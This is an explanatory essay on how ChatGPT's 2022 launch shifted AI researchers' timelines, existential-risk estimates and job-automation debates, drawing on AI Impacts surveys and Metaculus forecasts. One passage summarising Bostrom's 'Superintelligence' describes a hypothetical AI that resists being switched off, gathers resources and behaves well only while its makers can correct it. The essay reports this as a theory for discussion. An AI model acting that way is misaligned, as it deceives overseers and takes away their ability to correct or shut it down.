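# How the launch of ChatGPT changed views of the pace of AI progress and the debate over existential risk and jobs

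## What was ChatGPT, and what did people think about AI before it?

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed questions and requests in fluent prose. OpenAI, a San Francisco company founded in 2015, released it online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and anyone with an account could ask it for a recipe, an essay or a fix for faulty code. Over the next year, journalists, ministers and AI researchers argued about how fast AI was advancing, whether it would take people's jobs and whether it might one day kill everyone.

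Specialists had been having those arguments for decades before ChatGPT launched. Most of what the program could do had also existed for some time, in a less convenient form.

### How it worked, and how much of it was new

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Training starts with an enormous quantity of writing and a neural network, which can be thought of as a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions slightly better. After a great many repetitions, the parameters hold a lot of information about grammar, facts and style, because all of these help with prediction. To write something, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text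 and predicts the next one.

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 two and a half years before ChatGPT, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Older models usually needed retraining on thousands of labelled examples for each new task, but GPT-3 could often manage with a handful of examples typed in above the question, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction and 71.2% with added examples, which was then the best result for a system working without reference material. Readers struggled to tell its news articles from real ones. It did badly on some other tests, notably on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

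GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. Its successor, GPT-3, worked in much the same way but was larger and learned from 570 gigabytes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop of experts who found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from making the model and its training data bigger. Several expected the gains to continue.

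GPT-3 was awkward to use, though. It was trained to continue a text rather than follow instructions, so users had to phrase a request as the beginning of a text whose natural continuation was the answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's solution. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers had the language model answer thousands more requests and adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This last step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial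 and reward, and the whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These results mostly measure how much people liked the answers, and the new training lowered scores on certain standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that, with careful prompting, GPT-3 could already do several of the things that looked new in InstructGPT, such as summarising code. Human feedback made such abilities much easier to use, but it is less clear how much ability it added.

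ChatGPT was trained with the same method as InstructGPT, but on conversations instead of single instructions. According to the launch post by OpenAI (2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. The underlying model was from the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. The post illustrates the improvement with a user's question about when Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's reply accepted the premise and described Columbus as very excited to be there, while ChatGPT's noted that he had died in 1506 and then answered hypothetically. The post also acknowledged that ChatGPT could give plausible but wrong answers, was sensitive to small changes in wording, and was long-winded, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers' preference for longer answers.

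Not much of this was new at launch. Andrew Mayne, who hosted a podcast episode for OpenAI (2025), recalled that GPT-3.5 "had been out for months" and that ChatGPT looked like the same thing with an easier interface on the company's tests. Launch-day coverage was similar. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* treated the chatbot as one part of a wider model release. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* discussed it alongside two other chatbots, Google's LaMDA and Sparrow, which came from Google's sister company DeepMind and also used human feedback.

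When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it already had a considerably stronger model, GPT-4, and regarded the one it released as out of date. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026 that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022.

### What OpenAI expected

By most accounts, OpenAI did not expect much of ChatGPT. The team began work in early 2022, and *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the first outside testers did not know what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the data to train them, and went back to the general one "almost as a Hail Mary", in Kahn's paraphrase of Brockman. The company had to pay the roughly 200 people who tried the early version. It was still deciding whether to go ahead the night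 before the launch. Mark Chen, now the chief research officer, recalled on OpenAI's podcast that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, and many colleagues, including some who worked on safety, did not know that it had launched. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, says he spent the first day wondering whether the usage dashboard was broken. At the company's Christmas party a few weeks later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff the excitement would die down.

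People told most of these stories after ChatGPT had succeeded, and an accidental success makes a good story, so the accounts deserve some skepticism. In January 2023 Brockman described the launch as a gamble that he had doubted. In 2026 he described it as closer to a rehearsal, a way to get the servers into shape before GPT-4, which he had been sure would change the world. Kahn adds that OpenAI was raising a large sum from investors at the time, though the company calls the timing a coincidence. Still, OpenAI's lack of preparation fits its staff's claims that they did not foresee the demand. ChatGPT launched without any way to save past conversations, then ran out of specialised chips and database connections, and the login system became a bottleneck. Brockman says he misjudged how much people would want GPT-3.5, but he had no such doubts about the technology's future.

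### How many people used it

By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT reached one million users in five days. GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups, according to a tweet by Altman quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, but it was a tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was free for anyone to use.

The more famous number, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an outside estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported it for Reuters, along with the claim that no consumer application had ever grown faster. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reports 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and about 13 million a day by early 2023. TikTok had taken around nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram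 two and a half years.

The estimate is rough. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) cites a figure of 123 million from UBS's research, but calls them "unique visitors" in one place and "active users" in another. Data like this may well count someone twice if they visited once at home and once at work. Still, no plausible correction would make ChatGPT's early growth slow, and the later numbers are firmer. OpenAI's own research found more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever*.

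### The older argument about extinction

Long before ChatGPT, a small number of people worried that AI might cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual term for this kind of danger is existential risk. It covers a world in which everyone survives but machines permanently decide everything, but not a terrible war from which people eventually recover.

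I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human ability would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and he concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most of the later debate is about that condition. Good was rather hopeful, and he began his paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. Altman made a very similar claim about artificial general intelligence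 in a July 2022 tweet.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental work. People draw the line in different places, and Brockman told Stratechery that he had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". Forecasts of when AI will reach this or some other stated level are called AI timelines. A forecaster usually gives the year by which the chance is 50%, so a timeline of 2060 leaves a real possibility that AI will reach that level much sooner or much later.

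Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, expanded Good's proviso into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an extremely capable system could have almost any goal, so its ability would not guarantee good aims. He also argued that, for most goals, a system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because it could do little towards its goal without resources or once it was off. He added that a capable system with the wrong goal might behave well for as long as its makers could still correct it, so good behaviour in testing would prove little.

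The argument holds only if AI of very general ability is possible and people fail to notice or fix its faults while developing it. Critics disputed both points. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. Others rejected the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht told Kahn that "AGI is just silly".

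In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, as did prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis. The signatories called for research to make AI systems do what people want, which a researcher could support without believing any of Bostrom's argument. The letter does not mention extinction, although newspapers reported it as a warning of doom.

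The circle was small and intellectual, made up of philosophers, a few computer scientists, some wealthy technologists and many people who read one another's writing online. Brockman ran a weekly reading group on the subject at Stripe, the payments company where he worked until 2015, and recalls that AI safety then was "more philosophy". OpenAI came out of the same circle. Kahn describes a private dinner in July 2015, whose guests included Altman, Musk and Brockman, where everyone was convinced that AGI was possible and worried that Google would build it first.

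### The older argument about jobs

Far more people had heard of the other fear, technological unemployment. Karnofsky's *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* describes it as AI outcompeting people at enough jobs to cause a drastic and lasting rise in the unemployment rate. A lasting rise would differ from the past two centuries, in which machines have destroyed particular jobs but most of the workers, or at least their children, have found others.

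The best-known number in this debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning colleagues, they first judged whether a computer could, in principle, do all of the work in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using official ratings of how much each occupation requires abilities such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. They called the risk high where the model gave a probability above 70%.

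The 47% figure is therefore the share of jobs that looked technically automatable, perhaps within a decade or two, not a forecast of how many workers will lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne did not estimate whether employers would find the machines worth buying, or how many new jobs would appear. Their figure also depends heavily on treating everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks that individual workers perform. They found that people with the same job title do quite different things, and estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable.

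Frey and Osborne thought automation mainly threatened jobs in transport, office support and factory work, and that creative and social skills would be the hardest to automate. Someone who accepted their ranking would not have expected the first AI product to reach a mass public to write poems and screenplays.

Economists dominated the debate over jobs, along with trade unions, consultants and governments, and they relied on wage and employment records, while the people worried about extinction used thought experiments about machines that did not exist. The two groups had some contact. Frey and Osborne thanked Bostrom for his suggestions, and the research document that accompanied the 2015 letter listed AI's effect on the economy among its short-term topics and the control of very capable machines among its long-term ones. As Karnofsky observes, people tended to make the same division, treating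 unemployment as a near-term problem and the fate of humanity as a distant one. He was unusual in doubting that order. He thought an AI able to keep even low-skilled workers permanently unemployed would have to be so versatile that the more dangerous kind might arrive soon after it, or before.

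## What did AI researchers forecast before and after the launch?

Karnofsky was unsure which danger would come first, and the answer depends partly on how soon an AI could be versatile enough to do almost any job. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers about this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey opened on 5 October, ten months after the release.

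Over those fourteen months, the researchers' combined forecast for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. This is good evidence that expert opinion changed around the time of the launch. The size of the change is less certain, because researchers gave very different dates to questions that mean nearly the same thing, and their views on some other points hardly changed.

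### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues to take its surveys. For the 2016 and 2022 rounds, these were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on those two rounds. About 15% of the people invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics that Grace published in October 2025, adds that the team paid respondents around $50 each and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

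The fourth round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got answers from 10%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks that inherently require a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what would be adopted. They were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey*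 that this is a very high bar, because "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work. Many definitions of AGI require less, so the HLMI forecasts should not be read as forecasts of AGI.

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a curve, because a single date would hide how unsure people are. Half of them get the "fixed-probabilities" form, which asks in how many years the chance of HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the "fixed-years" form, which usually asks for the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team then fits a gamma curve to each person's three points. This smooth curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that control how soon and how steeply it rises. Finally, the team averages everyone's curves by taking the mean chance for each future year. The headline date is the year in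 which that mean reaches 50%.

Suppose only three people had answered. Ana gives a 10% chance within 4 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Clara gives the same chances for 40, 100 and 200 years. Ben, who got the fixed-years form, answers 5% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 80% within 50. The gamma curve that best fits his answers reaches 50% after about 31 years. At 30 years, Ana's curve is at 99%, Ben's at 48% and Clara's at 5%. The mean is just over 50%, so the group's forecast is 30 years.

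Now suppose Clara adopts Ben's answers. The group's forecast drops from 30 years to about 22, even though Ben is still the middle respondent and has not changed his answers. The headline date is therefore not the date a typical researcher would give, and it can move a long way if some people abandon very late forecasts. Very early forecasts have the most influence on the early part of the curve. In the original group, the combined chance reaches 10% after 7 years, almost entirely because of Ana. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, probably mostly because of a minority with very short timelines.

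Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the answers and combining them both require judgement, and other methods would be defensible too. Even small choices have some effect. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, and it became 2060 after minor changes to the code and data cleaning.

### The dates moved, but which dates?

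AI Impacts also asked about the full automation of labour, or FAOL, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
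| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both became much earlier between 2022 and 2023, and chance is unlikely to explain the change. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities form. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would turn up about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI and once in 200 for FAOL.

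ChatGPT's launch could explain the change in forecasts, but so could other events in the same period. By October 2023 OpenAI had also released GPT-4, Google and Anthropic had launched chatbots, and two widely publicised open letters had warned about AI's dangers. The surveys only date the change to a fourteen-month period, so they cannot separate the effects of these events. The HLMI forecast then moved another five years earlier over the fourteen months to December 2024. A temporary reaction to ChatGPT would not explain this further change, so researchers were probably also responding to developments after the launch.

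The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote either of them. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could surely do every occupation too, or come very close. Yet the 2023 respondents put HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116. A minister who asked that year when machines would be able to do all human work could have been given either date from the same survey. The 69-year gap is also about five times as large as the 13-year change in the HLMI forecast that made the news.

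Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they list some differences between the questions that might matter. If the two questions are about the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the form of the question changed the answers. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. People who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Someone who has just thought hard about a difficult case may well give a later date for the whole economy. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) adds that some people may have thought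 of physical work only when the question was about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would use the machines, despite being told not to.

Researchers who were asked about jobs gave much later dates than those who were asked about tasks, so neither date can be treated as their true view.

Changes in the forecasts over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asked each question in the same way in every round. The series for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is also more reliable than the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). The FAOL forecast shifted later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, even though OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in that period, and then shifted earlier by 48 years in little more than one year. It is hard to think of anything in AI research that would justify both shifts. Fewer people answered the FAOL question (774 in 2023, against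 1,714 for HLMI), and when many forecasts lie a century or more away, a modest number of respondents can shift the average by decades.

The HLMI forecast also depends on the form of the question. In 2023, people who got the fixed-probabilities form, which asks for years, put the 50% date 17 years away, while people who got the fixed-years form, which asks for probabilities, put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. The team does not know which form gives better forecasts and weights them equally, which produced the combined figure of 24 years. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, longer than either 2023 figure, so the difference between the forms does not explain away the change since then.

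The most recent answers AI Impacts has published are from December 2024. A small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 by the news site Cybernews suggests that many now expect human-level AI soon or think it has arrived. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% answered that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is much less than HLMI requires, so the results can't be used to extend the AI Impacts series.

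### What changed less

Forecasts for particular tasks came forward only slightly on average after ChatGPT's launch, which gives little sign that researchers thought the whole of AI was moving faster. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry and writing a hit song to proving a theorem that a top mathematics journal would publish. Each respondent got four tasks, so there were around 250 forecasts for each one. For the 32 tasks that had also been in the 2022 survey, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task came forward by an average of 1.0 year. Forecasts for 21 of these tasks moved earlier and forecasts for 11 moved later.

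The one-year shift in the task forecasts is larger than it sounds, because respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates could not have moved forward by 13 years as the HLMI date did. But a third of the task forecasts moved later, which suggests that researchers had not revised all their expectations at once. They seem to have changed their minds more about HLMI than about many of the tasks leading up to it.

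The 2016 survey included 18 of the tasks, and respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. They also expected machines to replace surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants later than the 2016 respondents had, and expected only AI researchers to be replaced sooner. Yet they thought machines would master everything earlier than the 2016 respondents had.

Some of the shift to later dates is unavoidable. If people in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021, respondents asked in 2023 for a future date could not give the same answer. AI Impacts also kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not it thought AI could already do it, so some respondents may have been disagreeing about what counts as success. Still, several years of disappointment over particular tasks would be a natural reason to give later dates, and that reason remained after ChatGPT arrived.

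Researchers' impressions of progress in their own specialities were fairly steady too. AI Impacts asked them whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% chose the second half, compared with 56% in 2022, before the launch, and 60% in 2023.

Researchers also did not become much more inclined to believe in Good's intelligence explosion, even though they now expected HLMI much sooner. In the survey's version, AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 gave this argument roughly even odds of being broadly correct. In each of the first three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI. The median estimate for within 30 years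 of HLMI rose slightly, from 50% in 2016 to 60%.

### How likely did they think a catastrophe was?

In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect was 5%. AI Impacts asks all respondents to give probabilities for five possible effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, including a median of 20% for "extremely good".

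It is a little surprising that this number did not change. Many people who worry about AI think the danger is greatest if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it, and on that view, expecting it 13 years sooner should mean expecting more risk. Perhaps most respondents do not see the connection, or do not accept it. Opinions may also have changed a bit without changing the median, because people answering questions like this tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

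In a second group of questions, AI Impacts defines disaster differently, as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and asks for its probability. This definition is close to what people in this debate usually mean by existential risk. In 2023, each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The general version covered disaster caused by future AI advances, another added a time limit of 100 years, and the third covered only disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

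The median answer in 2023 was 5% for both the general version and the version with a time limit, and 10% for the version about losing control. These answers are logically inconsistent, because every disaster caused by a loss of control over AI is also a disaster caused by AI, so the narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Describing how something could go wrong may make it easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable.

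The share of respondents who gave a chance of 10% or more similarly varied, from 38% to 51% across all the 2023 questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The wording about control produced the 51% figure. A newspaper could therefore have accurately reported the share of AI researchers as either "over a third" or "more than half".

The median is also a poor guide to how divided respondents were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question, reports that the median for the general version in 2023 was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, which shows that a sizeable minority gave very high numbers. The views of optimists and pessimists also overlapped. About 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the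 pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

In December 2024 the median for the general version of the question rose from 5% to 10%. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3%, only two points higher than in 2023, so respondents probably became only slightly more pessimistic, despite the doubled median. Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, so the median moves from one to the other once more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. That share was a little under half in 2023. In 2024, with all three versions combined, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. The 5% figure that newspapers still repeat is out of date for this question.

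Newspapers have often described these results as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the January 2024 headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of this. Grace accepts part of the criticism. Her questions combine extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment, and she says in the *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to each. She suspects that extinction accounts for a small part, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

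Researchers may take these risks seriously and still worry more about others. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Some 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Researchers were also divided on how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They were closer to agreement on safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more.

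### Who answered, and can they forecast?

Most people invited to take the surveys did not reply, which is the surveys' obvious weakness. A commenter called lilly raised it under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk. lilly argued that researchers who see little danger in AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. If so, the 5% would partly reflect who was interested enough to take part.

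Grace replies that the 2023 survey's 15% response rate was not unusually low for its size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to over 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. She adds that the invitation did not mention risk, and that extinction first came up on the survey's third page. Of the people who answered any questions in 2023, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction annoyed sceptical researchers enough to make them quit, more of them should have quit when they reached those questions.

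Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only about 10% said the topic was a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have been people who work on AI risk. Among those who had thought about it only a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part, but that does not explain the 5% median.

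For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who had chosen to attend an event about AI's existential risk at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%. Nothing in the AI Impacts results is close to this, but self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the wording, the form of the answers and the year also differed.

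These replies answer fairly well the suspicion that alarmed researchers inflated the median, but they are less useful against other kinds of bias. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part in 2023 and expected less extreme outcomes in either direction. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk. Grace concludes that a representative survey might have found shorter timelines and higher risk estimates. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. That would make the forecast dates too early, and the test based on how much people had thought about social effects does not rule out this bias.

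Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the 2024 round probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, the people closest to the newest systems, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. The response rate also dropped by a third after 2023, so the comparison between 2023 and 2024 is somewhat less reliable than the one between 2022 and 2023.

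The change of venues in 2023 probably does not explain that year's shift in forecasts. If the four new venues had attracted people with shorter timelines, opinion could have appeared to change when it had not. But Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar views to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

AI Impacts draws up a new invitation list for each survey and does not follow the same people, so the change in forecasts does not show that individuals changed their minds. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, so many had not started when AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016. Newcomers with shorter timelines may explain some of the change since then, but they are less likely to explain a 13-year shift between two surveys only fourteen months apart.

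A more basic objection is that AI researchers may be bad at forecasting AI progress, since knowing how to build AI systems is different from knowing when somebody will build a much better one. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University said of the 2023 results that such polls "don't have a good track record", Breezyscroll reported. The answers also give reason for doubt. Respondents differ from one another by many decades, so they cannot all be right. The group's forecast also doubles when the question is asked in a different form, so its opinion is not very settled.

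Earlier results are another reason for caution. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, whose median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The AI Impacts forecasts of 2023 and 2024 fall within the same ten years. The earlier survey asked a different group of people, so the match does not mean that expert opinion shifted and then returned to where it began. But choosing different experts can apparently change the forecast date by as much as the arrival of ChatGPT did.

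Small probabilities are especially hard to judge. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is minuscule and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, and that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result. These replies are sensible, but an effect that large is still alarming and would be worth testing on the AI researchers themselves.

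Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that they are reliable. But people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and she argues that the surveys show this is false, even if the respondents judge the exact odds badly. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone depends on someone's view of what it will be able to do and when. She would rather have the guesses of a few thousand researchers than an adviser's unstated guess.

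## Did AI progress speed up, or did people notice it?

The 13-year shift in researchers' forecasts may mean that they thought AI was advancing faster than before, or that they found out late how far it had already come.

ChatGPT's launch showed millions of people what language models could already do, and it set off a commercial race that may have sped up research. It may also have come in the middle of a run of other advances. If the launch mostly revealed existing progress, people who followed the research closely should have revised their forecasts before it. If the race sped up research, tests of AI systems should show faster improvement some time after the launch, once the new investment had taken effect. If other advances changed people's views, forecasts should have moved when those advances appeared.

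The evidence mostly suggests that in 2022 and 2023 people were noticing progress that had already happened. Those who followed AI closely changed their expectations most in the spring of 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT. Measured progress sped up only from about 2024, and by then the effects of the AI race are hard to separate from those of new training methods.

### The forecasts that moved before the launch

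Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and can revise their forecasts at any time. Its running median can date a change of opinion to within days, while the AI Impacts surveys are a year or more apart. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of the site's two long-running questions about AGI.

An early version of that question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four tests that a single system must pass. It must converse well enough to win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot competition. It must also score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading, match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus calls this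 "weakly general" AI. Its harder question, about "general" AI, adds tests that include robotics. Even passing those tests falls well short of HLMI, so the Metaculus dates don't contradict the much later ones from AI Impacts.

The median for weakly general AI moved like this:

| Date | Median forecast | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early April 2022 | about 2042 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 |
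| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | Gato |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | ChatGPT |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | GPT-4 |

In less than three months in 2022, the forecast date moved about 13 years closer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) links the April part of that shift to three pieces of news. OpenAI had presented DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and Google had presented PaLM, a very large language model. DeepMind had argued, in a paper on its Chinchilla model, that developers could get better results from the same amount of computing by training their models more efficiently.

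The blog's author found the size of the reaction odd. Forecasters had halved their expected wait in about a week, although he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. He suggested that a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky had frightened them. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI risk, and Yudkowsky, one of its most influential writers, had just announced there that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon. His post contained no new argument about dates.

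The number of forecasters had also risen from 284 to 354 in a month, according to a comment by basil.halperin on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022). If the newcomers expected AGI sooner, the median would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. The median had already been around 2032 in 2020. It then moved later by fifteen years, so part of the spring revision reversed that shift.

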